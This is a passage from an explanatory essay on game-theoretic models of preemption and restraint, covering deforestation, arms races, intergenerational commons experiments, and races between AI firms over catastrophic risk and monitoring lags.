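That result requires the technology to be equally dangerous in every period. In an appendix, Pitsuwan considers two users and lets the danger change. Suppose λ falls from 0.5 to 0.3 because people learn to handle the technology better, q is 0.50, and nobody discounts the future. The second user will go ahead, since its expected damage is at most 0.15 and its benefit is 0.2. Without a successor, the first user would expect to lose 0.05 by going ahead. But its use prevents 0.075 of expected damage later, so it goes ahead as well. Because progress in safety makes the successor willing to use the technology, the first user has a reason to use it while the expected damage from its own use still exceeds the benefit.

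When there is no end date, Pitsuwan regards all the equilibria as equally focal, meaning that nothing in the model would lead users to expect one over another. The paper does argue for the short-sighted equilibrium on the grounds that it exists for every discount factor. As δ falls, the range of thresholds shrinks towards 0.40. But δ is 0.9 in the example, so predicting whether users would preempt or hold back would require finding out what they expect of their successors.

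### When preemption helps and when damage lasts

A social planner, who counts the harm to both users alive during a catastrophe, would use the technology at any q up to 0.58. A planner who cared only about the current period would stop at 0.20. The social planner's limit is higher because each safe use is evidence that the technology is harmless, and all later users benefit from that evidence. Selfish users ignore this benefit, so at q = 0.50 the short-sighted and cautious equilibria have too little use. A preemptive equilibrium with a threshold of 0.58 matches the planner's choice, although nobody in it is trying to help later users. With a higher threshold there is too much use. At q = 0.65, for example, society would be better off if the technology did not exist.

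In the example, this lucky match requires a δ between about 0.61 and 0.96. Less patient users take too many risks in every equilibrium, and more patient ones take too few. Giving earlier users some say in the decision, but less than the current user has, can correct impatient users' excessive risk-taking. It cannot help when users already take too few risks, because earlier users share the danger but get none of the benefit. If earlier users had as much power as the current user, the thresholds in the example would lie between 0.16 and 0.26, far below the best threshold for society.

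The information from a trial can also be a reason to use a technology more. *Policy experimentation, political competition, and heterogeneous beliefs* describes parties that care about voters but disagree about which policies work. A governing party that may lose power experiments more than one sure to keep it, because the results reduce this disagreement and so make the party less likely to face a very different opponent in a close election.

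The assumption that a catastrophe is over by the next period is strong, especially for AI. Pitsuwan also considers damage that lasts for two periods or more and concludes that preemption disappears, but it only weakens. The highest equilibrium threshold falls from 0.73 to 0.28, which is below the short-sighted threshold of 0.40, but 0.40 is no longer the right comparison. A user who expected its successor to hold back would now suffer the damage in both periods of its life, so it would stop at s/(λ(1 + δ)), or 0.21. Expecting the successor to go ahead still raises the threshold to 0.28.

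If the damage is permanent, the planner's threshold falls to 0.10. The users' thresholds are higher, between 0.17 and 0.28, because users ignore damage after their own lifetimes. They then use the technology too much in every equilibrium, and preemption no longer helps.

A larger catastrophe lowers all the equilibrium thresholds in this model, because using the technology always adds to the total risk. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gets a different result for two rivals in a winner-takes-all race to build artificial general intelligence. A catastrophe does both rivals the same harm whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out of the comparison that determines when they deploy. Tan finds that a more harmful catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss. In Pitsuwan's model, greater danger can also encourage use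 if the catastrophe becomes more likely instead of larger. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the highest threshold from 0.73 to 0.89, because a successor who goes ahead will then probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

### Do people hold back for their successors?

In several experiments, one group of participants passes a shared resource on to the next. Participants might take too much because they don't care about their successors or because they distrust them. In Pitsuwan's model, only expectations about the successor can cause preemption, since users care only about themselves.

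Most participants in experiments give some weight to those who come after them. *When money is not enough* (Testori and Lo Iacono, 2026) reports two online experiments with 1,167 and 1,093 people in the United States. Groups of four shared a pool of 100 units for ten rounds. In each round, a participant could take 11% of the pool, 5% or nothing, and the pool then grew by 30%. Some groups learned that a new group would inherit what they left if it was at least 20 units. These groups were about 21 percentage points more likely to leave at least 20 units than groups with no successors. A bonus of one third for choosing 5% had no statistically significant effect by itself on whether groups left that much.

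Part of the difference may have come from the target. Groups with successors could see after each round whether they were above 20 units, while the others had no such target. The target was also easy to meet. In a 2014 experiment by Hauser and colleagues, which Testori and Lo Iacono cite, a group had to leave about half of the resource, and only 4 of 18 games reached a second generation even though 68% of participants cooperated.

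A few greedy people can ruin a resource that most of their contemporaries want to save. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, separated the effect of contemporaries from the effect of successors. At a science festival in Montpellier, 137 people each decided alone for a whole generation, while 123 others shared the decision with two contemporaries. A generation could take up to 60 units. If it took 30 or fewer, the stock recovered fully, but if it took more, later generations got nothing. In the first generation, 98% of those who decided alone took no more than half, compared with only 70% of those in groups of three, measured against their own maximum.

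Participants who decided alone had reason to wonder whether saving the stock was worthwhile, since the next person could destroy it. Almost all of them saved it anyway. They may have trusted their successors or wanted to do their part regardless. Bayle and colleagues attribute the lower rate of saving in groups to pessimism about fellow members, but they did not ask participants what they expected. They also suspect that their participants, who were visitors to a science festival, care more about the environment than most people do.

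Fischer, Irlenbusch and Sadrieh (2004) did ask this in an older experiment, and the answers do not suggest pessimism. For *An intergenerational common pool resource experiment*, they recruited 144 people at the University of Bonn. In groups of three, each person chose how hard to exploit a resource, from 1 to 8. The group did best if everyone chose 3, while selfish players would each choose 6 in equilibrium. The resource grew slowly in one version and quickly in another. In a third, every group started afresh, so nobody's choice affected a successor.

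| Version | Average effort | Effort predicted for each contemporary |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 5.42 | 4.25 |
| Fast growth | 4.38 | 3.99 |
| Fresh start | 5.27 | 4.92 |

Participants whose successors inherited a slow-growing resource took no less than participants who had no successors. By the fourth generation, every slow-growth chain had less than a quarter of its original stock left. Yet participants in these chains expected more restraint from others than participants in the fresh-start version did. Almost two thirds of them took more than they expected their contemporaries to take. Almost half did so and underestimated how much the others would take, which Fischer and colleagues call optimistic free-riding.

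They may still have distrusted their successors. Someone who expects later groups to deplete a slow-growing stock may see little point in saving it. That would also explain why people were more restrained when the resource grew quickly. But Fischer and colleagues asked for predictions only about contemporaries.

### Separating distrust from indifference

If participants share in their successors' earnings, indifference to those successors is no longer a good explanation for taking too much. Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues (2015) applied this idea in an experiment with 162 participants, reported in *Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments*. Groups of three played in chains, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. Each participant ordered between 1 and 11 tokens. Ordering 7 paid best in the current round, but every token ordered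 reduced what the group in the next round could earn.

In some chains, the same three people played every round and kept all their earnings. In others, three new people played each round. Some newcomers earned money only from their own round, while others also received an amount equal to everything later players in their role earned, which gave them the same financial reason to care about the future as the people who stayed for the whole chain.

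| Who played | Chains | Average group order | Estimated long-run order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people throughout | 6 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| New people, paid for later rounds too | 5 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| New people, paid for their own round only | 4 | 18.0 | 17.6 |

A total of 12 tokens was best for everyone over time, and 21 was best for a group that cared only about its own round. People who stayed approached 12. Newcomers with the same financial incentives ordered about four tokens more than they did in the long run, which was statistically significant. Newcomers with no stake in later rounds ordered fewer than two tokens more than the other newcomers, which was not significant. They still stayed well below 21, so they were not wholly indifferent to the future.

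Sherstyuk and colleagues attribute the extra four tokens mainly to uncertainty about what others, including successors, would do. The advice participants left for the next round supports this. Among those who said they were thinking of their own long-term interest, people who stayed mostly recommended 4 tokens or fewer, while newcomers with a stake in later rounds mostly recommended 5 or 6.

But people who stayed also had time to get used to their two contemporaries, so distrust within a group could account for some of the difference. Free-riding could also account for some of it. In 53% of the roles filled by newcomers with a stake in the future, players typically ordered more than they expected their contemporaries to order, compared with 28% of the roles filled by people who stayed. Sherstyuk and colleagues add that newcomers and people who stayed may have reacted differently to the risk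 that the chain would end. The averages are also imprecise because there were only 15 chains, and a simple comparison of chain averages finds no significant difference between people who stayed and newcomers with the same incentives.

The payoffs also limited how much distrust could affect choices in this game. Each token reduced the next group's earnings by the same amount, however many tokens that group ordered, so participants who expected greedy successors had as much reason to leave them a better starting point as those who expected restraint. Caring about later earnings was enough to justify ordering 6 tokens instead of 7. The only selfish reason to go down to 4 was the hope that others would respond with restraint, and distrust could remove that hope. In Pitsuwan's model, expecting the successor to take the risk makes restraint less valuable, but none of these experiments gave participants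 that reason to act first.

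## How doubt about successors' aims changes the choice

In Harstad's model, all the parties have the same aims, and so do all the users in Pitsuwan's, so each knows what its successor will want. A real leader has to guess, and may suspect that the next leader will exploit no matter what anyone else does. Even if few leaders would do this, others may exploit because they fear being followed by one who would, which gives still others a reason to exploit.

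A simple calculation, which comes from none of the works discussed here, shows when this process gets out of hand. Suppose that a share e of leaders always exploits. The rest respond to the share x of leaders that they expect to exploit. For each extra percentage point in x, another m points of leaders join in. Expectations are then correct when

x = e + m·x, or x = e/(1 − m)

If 5% of leaders always exploit, the total share that exploits is 10% at m = 0.5 and about 16% at m = 0.69, the slope in Harstad's example of Brazil. It is 50% at m = 0.9, and at m = 0.95 everyone exploits. When m is well below 1, a very small share of unrestrained leaders has only a small effect, but once m reaches 1, any such share is enough to make everyone exploit. The answer therefore depends mostly on m, which is how strongly ordinary leaders respond to fear.

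### A small chance that someone clears the forest

In the abstract of the 2020 version of *The Conservation Multiplier*, Harstad stressed that a small probability of exploitation by some future government can set off a domino effect with rapid exploitation. In the 2022 manuscript, Harstad instead stressed small changes in any of the model's values, such as the price of farm products.

The basic model has no government that always clears everything, but the Brazilian numbers can be used to estimate roughly how the risk of one would affect other parties. If every later term brought a 1% chance that a reckless party would come to power and clear all the remaining forest at once, ordinary parties would clear about 8% per term instead of 2.1%. With a 5% chance, they would clear about 18%. Most of the increase comes from Harstad's assumption that all parties share the cost of clearing, which is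 very high when a party clears everything at once. If the reckless party bore that cost alone, the figures would be about 4% and 7%. A small chance of a reckless successor can therefore increase exploitation several times over, but ordinary parties would still leave most of the forest standing each term.

Harstad's own extension has two parties that disagree about how much to clear. Party D would ideally clear nothing, while party R would ideally clear a certain share each term. Harstad sets the private premium Δ to zero, so identical parties would not produce a domino effect. Each party knows what the other wants, but not which of them will govern in a later term.

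| R's ideal rate | R governs 1 term in 7 | R governs half the time | R governs 6 terms in 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | D clears 1%, R 12% | D clears 1%, R 11% | D clears 2%, R 10% |
| 20% | D clears 2%, R 26% | D clears 4%, R 22% | D clears 5%, R 20% |
| 30% | D clears 5%, R 40% | D clears 8%, R 33% | D clears 9%, R 31% |

If R's ideal is 30% and each party governs half the time, D clears 8% whenever it is in power. All of this clearing is preemptive, since D would clear nothing if it were sure of governing forever. Even if R governs only one term in seven, D clears 5%.

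A milder disagreement has much less effect. When R's ideal is 10%, D clears only 1% or 2%. A small departure from a party's ideal does it very little harm, but the harm grows disproportionately as the departure gets larger.

R also clears more than its ideal, although D leaves it plenty of forest. From R's point of view, D mismanages the land by leaving trees where there should be farms. Forest that passes to D is therefore worth less to R than forest R could manage itself, so R clears more while it can. This motive is stronger the less often R governs, and when R governs one term in seven, it clears 40% instead of 30%. Harstad proves that a party clears least when it expects its successor to follow the party's own ideal, and clears more if it expects either a greedier or a more cautious successor. Morpurgo's team suspected the same motive in people who clear land before a close election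 for fear of stricter laws.

A party that thinks its successor is equally likely to clear too much or too little will therefore clear more than a party that is sure of a like-minded successor. Outside help for the cautious side can also backfire. Harstad notes that if a donor pays D to conserve even more, R may respond by clearing more.

### How rare hawks make others arm

Rival governments often do not know each other's aims. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two governments that decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons. Each has to decide how to act towards a rival that may be unrestrained, although neither is the other's successor.

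Arming costs a government c, an amount that only it knows. A government that arms alone gains g, and one that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses d. If it thinks that its rival will arm with probability x, it does best to arm when

c < g + x(d − g)

A government whose cost is below g is a hawk, which arms whatever it expects its rival to do. One whose cost is above d is a dove, which never arms. Governments in between arm only if they are afraid enough of their rival.

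Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, work through a version in which costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Let the maximum be 100 and let g be 5, so that 5% of governments are hawks. The share that arms is then x = 0.05 + x(d − 5)/100. This is the formula from the start of the section, with m equal to (d − 5)/100:

| Loss from being the only one unarmed (d) | Share of doves | m | Share that arms |
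|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45% | 0.50 | 10% |
| 74 | 26% | 0.69 | 16% |
| 95 | 5% | 0.90 | 50% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.95 | 100% |

In the last row, the 5% who are hawks arm in any case. A government that expects only them to arm will arm if its own cost is below 9.75, which raises the share that arms to 9.75%. Governments with costs up to about 14.3 then arm as well, followed by those up to 18.5, and so on until every government arms. Yet 95% of these governments would stay unarmed if they were sure their rival would too. In the third row, just 5% of doves is enough to stop the process halfway.

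Even a tiny number of hawks can be enough to make everyone arm. In the 2004 paper, this happens for any positive g if the distribution of costs meets what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. The condition requires that, for every possible cost c, the share of governments with costs below c, multiplied by d, is at least c. A government that expects all those with lower costs to arm then always prefers to arm too.

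The condition fails if there are too few governments of intermediate toughness for fear to spread. Suppose d is 110 but only 2% of governments have costs below 50. If a government with a cost of 50 expects only that 2% to arm, its average loss from staying unarmed is just 2.2, so it does not arm. For small g, peace is then possible, but so is an arms race if everyone expects one. A small group of hawks who differ sharply from everyone else can therefore do less harm than an even smaller group at the end of a continuous range.

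Baliga and Sjöström also find that the fear has to be mutual. If everybody knows one side's cost, no chain of suspicion can start on that side, and peace is very likely to be possible when hawks are rare. This suggests that a leader who could prove its own aims might not need to learn its rival's.

### When talk can help

Governments can rarely prove that their aims are peaceful, and even a hawk has reason to claim to be peaceful, because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström still find an equilibrium in which unenforceable messages prevent most arms races.

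Before deciding whether to arm, each government tells its rival that it is either a hawk or a dove. The toughest governments, which will arm whatever their rival says, say "dove" to keep the rival off guard. Governments with high arming costs also say "dove", truthfully. Those with costs slightly above the toughest group's want most to match their rival's choice, so they say "hawk" because they will then learn from the exchange exactly what the rival will do. If both governments say "hawk", neither arms, since neither belongs to the toughest group. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", only the toughest governments arm.

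The messages help because the fairly tough governments reveal themselves. Those that say "dove" are then either very tough or peaceful, with none in between, so fear cannot spread from the toughest to the peaceful.

Talk works better when hawks are rarer. Suppose costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and d is 110. Without talk, every government arms. With talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations imply that neither side arms in about 39% of cases if 5% of governments are hawks, 58% if 1% are, and 82% if 0.1% are. If the gain from arming alone is large, most governments are hawks and talk does not help.

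Naval history has examples of both sincere and insincere doves. Baliga and Sjöström regard Churchill's proposal of a pause in British and German shipbuilding for 1913 as sincere, but Germany responded like a hawk and the race went on. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to keep the agreement and used such treaties to rearm in safety.

An outsider's message can do the opposite. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, an extremist who wants country A to attack country B knows the aims of A's leader and can publicly provoke conflict. He does so only when it will tip A's leader into aggression, so B's leader has good reason to take the provocation seriously. Even his silence is alarming, because it may mean that A's leader was going to attack anyway. Both leaders would be better off without him, but neither can safely ignore him while expecting the other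 to respond.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models two groups whose members meet over successive generations. Each group is either normal or bad, and bad groups always fight. Older members can send costly messages to younger members of the other group, who remember only vaguely what they saw when young. These messages can prevent unnecessary wars, but they can entrench a stalemate once violence has started.

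### New leaders in the same state

A state's aims may change when its leader does. In *The Turnover Trap*, Wolford (2007) models crises in which a state's successive leaders differ in their willingness to fight and keep it private. A new leader may bluff to gain a reputation for toughness, and foreign rivals may test the bluff. Binghamton University, describing later work by Wu, Licht and Wolford, calls this a trap because neither leader wants to fight.

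Some changes of leader are more dangerous than others. *Same as the Old Boss?* finds that the trap requires both enough uncertainty about the new leader's resolve and an expectation that the two sides will deal with each other again. Whether both conditions hold depends on the political system and on how the leader came to power.

A successor can also undo a deal. In Wolford's (2012) model, from *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining*, new leaders can renegotiate the settlements they inherit, and the terms of a settlement affect whether the current leader stays in office. A foreign state that fears a hawkish successor may therefore demand less from a dovish leader, since a good deal could help that leader keep power.

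The same fear can also lead to war. In the model in *Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018), the foreign state attacks a leader it knows prefers peace, because it would lose a peaceful settlement as soon as a hawk took over. A sufficiently decisive war can make the settlement last. So whether an expected hawk brings concessions or an attack depends partly on whether force can achieve something the next leader cannot reverse.

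### A rival that may never stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine this kind of doubt in a race between two AI firms. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop, after which it cannot restart. Its profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end all profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

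If neither firm doubts that the other is rational, both stop when they can see each other's decisions immediately and the technology is dangerous enough. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be of a type that never stops, and that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Trust is the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

In their numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers it at 25%, if the unit of time is a year. Disaster comes after one year of racing on average, and the firms discount the future at 10%. Measured in years of current profit, the three basic outcomes have these values:

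| Outcome | Value to a firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both firms race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops now and its rival never does | 0.74 |

A firm that stops in vain loses only 0.44, while a joint stop would gain it 8.8. It can therefore be worth stopping even if the rival is probably irrational. When news of a stop takes two years on average, the formulas give three zones:

- With trust below about 9%, the firms race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
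- With trust between 9% and 17%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they never stop. Neither firm is willing to go first if it expects the other to race until it hears the news.
- With trust above 17%, going first is better than racing forever. Two rational firms may still fail to stop, but the probability is at most 4.4% when trust is 50%, and below 0.1% when trust is 90%.

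A firm that thinks its rival has a four-in-five chance of being unstoppable should therefore still prefer stopping to racing forever. In the arms race, by contrast, a tiny share of hawks was enough to make everyone arm. One reason for the difference is that all rational firms in *Racing to Ruin* have the same payoffs, so there are no slightly reckless firms to frighten slightly less reckless ones. Baliga and Sjöström make a similar point about an earlier model with only two types of state, in which rare greedy states give the others no reason to arm. If real laboratories differ by degrees in how reckless they are, restraint may be less robust than Fudenberg and Koh's thresholds imply.

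The thresholds also depend on the assumption of extreme danger. If disaster came after an average of 20 months instead of 12, the trust needed to avoid an otherwise certain race would rise from 9% to about 38%. Continuing is worth more to a firm when the race is less dangerous, so a firm that stops in vain gives up more.

### Why faster monitoring can hurt before it helps

Suppose that trust is one in twelve, close to the level in an example that Fudenberg and Koh use. A firm can stop at a time when it expects a rational rival to stop too. It can also wait for news that its rival has stopped and only then stop itself, or it can stop first and hope that its rival follows. Their formulas give these values:

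| Average delay before news of a stop | Stop at the same time | Wait for news | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 5 months | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.23 | 1.18 |

With a delay of four years, a firm that waited for news would probably race on long after its rival had stopped, risking disaster throughout. Rational firms can therefore stop together. With a delay of one year, the added risk is small enough that each firm would rather keep racing until it learns that the other has stopped, so a joint stop breaks down. But the delay is still too long for either firm to be willing to stop first, so both race forever.

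When the delay falls to five months, stopping first becomes better than racing, because a rational rival will soon find out and follow. One firm leading and the other following is then a possible equilibrium. But at this low level of trust, Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the probability that two rational firms never stop is still about 76%.

At this level of trust, the harmful range of delays is about seven months to two and a quarter years. If trust is below about 5%, no speed of monitoring prevents a race. If trust is much higher, a race is not certain even when news is slow. An inspection system that reports a stop somewhat faster could therefore do harm if trust is very low and the firms had been relying on an agreed date.

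These results assume that stops are permanent. A laboratory that halts a training run can usually resume it, and its rival knows this. Fudenberg and Koh say that their limit on how far firms race no longer holds if stops are reversible, because rivals can threaten to resume. The same threat could also lead firms to stop earlier, with each holding back to keep the other from racing again.

They also consider danger that remains after everyone has stopped racing, as it might if firms keep running a hazardous system. Even if this risk is high, it gives no one a reason to stop when it is steady, because stopping would not remove it. More of this risk can even prolong the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

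### When doubt favours waiting

The prospect of a new leader can sometimes also make war less likely, according to an argument by the political scientist Robert Schub described in The World's *The leftovers* (2021). Peace can be expensive, because a state may have to maintain large forces to deter its rival. If the rival's leader looks secure, the state may prefer to fight now rather than pay for those forces for years. If the leader may soon be gone, the state has a reason to keep paying and see whether the next one is easier to live with.

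Schub's argument is nearly the reverse of the one in *Wars of Succession*, where the rival's current leader is a dove and the state fears a change. Schub considers a situation that is already bad and that a change may improve. By this logic, a laboratory would have less reason to preempt a reckless competitor whose management might soon be replaced.

Fear of a rival can also make a government back down. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that expecting aggression makes a side more aggressive when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes a side less aggressive, as in a game of chicken, where a driver who expects the other to go straight does better to swerve. In Harstad's model, D clears more if it expects R to clear more, but R clears less if it expects D to clear more, because D's policy is then closer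 to R's ideal.

Two rivals are sometimes both safer when one does not know the other's motives. *The Hobbesian Trap* gives an example in which a small country decides how much to invest in weapons of mass destruction, and a major power then decides whether to attack. The small country does not know whether the major power is greedy, in which case weapons would deter it, or fearful, in which case weapons would provoke it.

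Suppose a greedy power attacks if the chance that a small country is armed is below 30%, and a fearful one attacks if that chance is above 60%. The country can then avoid attack by either power if it invests enough to make the chance 30% and never reveals whether its arms programme succeeded. If compulsory inspections revealed the result, the fearful power would attack if the country were armed, and the greedy power would attack if it were not.

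## When a leader shares the risk of disaster with its rival

A leader that slows down gives its rival time to catch up. If a disaster would ruin both companies, a rival that has caught up has its own reason to slow down, so the leader loses its lead but the race becomes safer. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* analyzes when this trade-off benefits the leader. In its model, a firm that has stopped can start again, unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*.

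### Two firms and a safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and their capability grows at that speed. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that people can handle safely, rises at a constant speed g whatever the firms do. A firm that stays at the threshold by growing at speed g is pacing.

The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm moves further past the threshold. A pause does not remove this risk at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

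Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both firms gain when both advance. The firms care only about profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

In the main example α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2 and the discount rate is 3. The danger is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance above it. If both firms race from the threshold, the chance of disaster is 33% within half a unit of time and 80% within one unit. Since this risk keeps changing, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, h, the constant disaster rate that would give racing the same value as the actual risk does, which is 0.9 in this example.

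Pacing is worthwhile for a firm if the hazard it avoids, h, is greater than the profit growth it gives up. A firm that paces slows down by 1 − g. If both firms pace, each firm's profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, because the rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. A firm that paces alone gives up (1 − g)α, or 1.0. Avoiding a hazard of 0.9 therefore justifies the smaller loss but not the larger one.

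| Effective hazard h | In the example | Markov perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, and never permanent pacing from the threshold |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing everywhere |

Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs because a firm then gives up less speed by pacing. When g is 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

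The example's numbers are hard to match to real companies. If a unit of time were a year, a discount rate of 3 would make profit a year from now worth only 5% of profit today. If the firms discounted the future at 10% a year, a unit of time would be 30 years, and the cutoffs would be disaster rates of 1.7% and 3.3% a year. But a firm's own racing would then raise its profit by less than 7% a year. The cutoffs rise in proportion to the gains from racing. If a firm's own progress raised its profit at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's progress lowered it at 25% a year, the cutoffs would be 12.5% and 25% a year, so the firms would have to expect a very dangerous race before they paced voluntarily.

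### What the follower does after catching up

Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. The leader slows to half speed and the follower races. This does no harm at first, because the follower is still behind a safe leader. After 0.2 units of time, the firms are level.

The table shows how much three scenarios are worth to the leader, in multiples of its current rate of profit. The breakdown into two periods follows from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

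| Course of events | First 0.2 units of time | Afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader slows, then both pace | 0.1504 | 0.2195 | 0.3699 |
| Leader slows, then both race | 0.1504 | 0.1892 | 0.3396 |
| Both race from the start | 0.1617 | 0.1831 | 0.3448 |

Slowing down leaves the leader about 0.011 worse off in the first period. If the follower races on after catching up, the leader has delayed the danger only briefly and lost its lead, so it would have done better to race from the start. If the follower starts pacing instead, the leader is clearly better off for having slowed down. The leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do once they are level, and at this level of danger either expectation can be correct.

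A leader has more reason to slow down when its lead is short, because it alone bears the losses from slowing down until the follower catches up. In the example, slowing down at once is better for the leader than racing forever only if the lead is below about 0.29. A follower that races hard therefore gives the leader more reason to slow down. When h is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold slows down however long its lead is.

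A leader that is already above the threshold may race first and pause later. This happens only if the danger grows with distance above the threshold, because the risk just above it is then low enough for a little more capability to be worth having. Fudenberg and Koh give a case with g at 0.9 and h just above the upper cutoff. The leader races briefly, then pauses and lets the follower catch up. Both then wait for safety to arrive and pace together from there. If the danger is the same at every distance above the threshold, the leader either pauses immediately or never pauses.

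Firms also do not pause if they are too far above the threshold, because safety would take too long to reach and the danger would continue in the meantime. In the main example, firms that are level with each other pause if they are less than about 0.65 above the threshold and otherwise race forever. A leader that hopes to slow down eventually therefore cannot delay indefinitely.

### Capabilities that a rival cannot see

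The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees immediately how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, with the model earning money and creating risk only once it is public. To sustain mutual restraint, each firm paces as long as what it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing too, and races forever once it sees a breach.

A firm that breaks the agreement can race unseen during the lag before its rival finds out. The rival can never close the resulting lead, because both firms then race at full speed. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, rising towards 0.417 as the lag grows. Cheating becomes worth more than pacing when the lag passes about 0.61 units of time, long enough to build a lead of 0.30.

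The lag matters only at intermediate levels of danger. If h is below the lower cutoff, permanent pacing fails at every lag. If h is above the upper cutoff, firms can pace at any lag, because a firm would not gain by racing ahead even if its rival never responded by racing. Racing together also remains an equilibrium at every lag by the standard Fudenberg and Koh apply here.

They suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators report on internal AI models, and cite METR as an example. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. The pilot covered a single month. For pacing to last in the model, evaluators would also have to tell each company quickly how far its rivals had got.

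The model assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Even with perfect reporting, two real laboratories might place it differently. The more pessimistic one could then mistake its rival's pacing for a breach and start the race that both wanted to avoid.

### An older model in which information is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began the modelling of AI races of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report published in a journal in 2016. In their model, several teams compete once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe. The team with the highest ability minus precaution wins. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's safe AI is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at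 full enmity it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's ability and the best team is ahead of the second by 0.2. If the best team chose a precaution level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.3. At full enmity it would, since a 30% chance of success is better than losing. The best team must lower its precautions to 0.2 before the second team has nothing to gain by undercutting it. The best team then wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. In general, its precaution level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At half the enmity, the same lead would allow a level of 0.4.

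In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful, because the race ends as soon as one team wins and the leader can take only the precautions that its lead allows. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, by contrast, a leader that was too far ahead raced on. Their firms keep earning after the follower catches up, and joint pacing can start soon if the lead is short.

The two models also disagree about information. Take two teams at full enmity whose abilities vary twice as much as the advantage that a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give these risks:

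| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 33% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% |

A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions sharply. A team that knows nothing about either team's ability sees an even chance of winning, and in this case the extra chance it would gain by cutting precautions is not worth the danger. When every team's ability is known, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 67%.

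In this model each team chooses its precautions once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does. The teams learn only how close the contest is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, information lets a firm respond to a breach, and the prospect of that response prevents the breach. Whether it would be safe to publish laboratories' internal progress therefore depends on whether rivals have time to respond before somebody wins. Secrecy looks better if the next AI model is likely to decide the race.

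### How the cost of disaster drops out of the decision

Tan considers two rivals at the end of a race to build artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy takes nearly all of the prize if its system is safe, but both suffer the same disaster if it is not.

Suppose the prize is worth 3, deployment costs 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing. The first to deploy expects a net gain of 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4, before counting the harm from a disaster. Both sides bear the 20% risk of disaster, whoever deploys.

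| Cost of disaster to each side | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.6 | −4 | 0 |
| 40 | −6.6 | −8 | 0 |

In both rows, deploying first is better by 1.4 than letting the rival deploy, because the expected loss from disaster is the same either way. Each side prefers going first to going second once the prize exceeds 1.25. But deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if the prize exceeds 6.25, or 11.25 if the loss from disaster is 40. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. It widens as the disaster gets worse, because only the upper threshold rises.

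In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs because a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive, so the harm from a failed first strike counts only against striking. The Lowy Institute published a shorter version of the argument, which concludes that mutually assured destruction no longer deters when the risk is shared and only the winner gets the prize.

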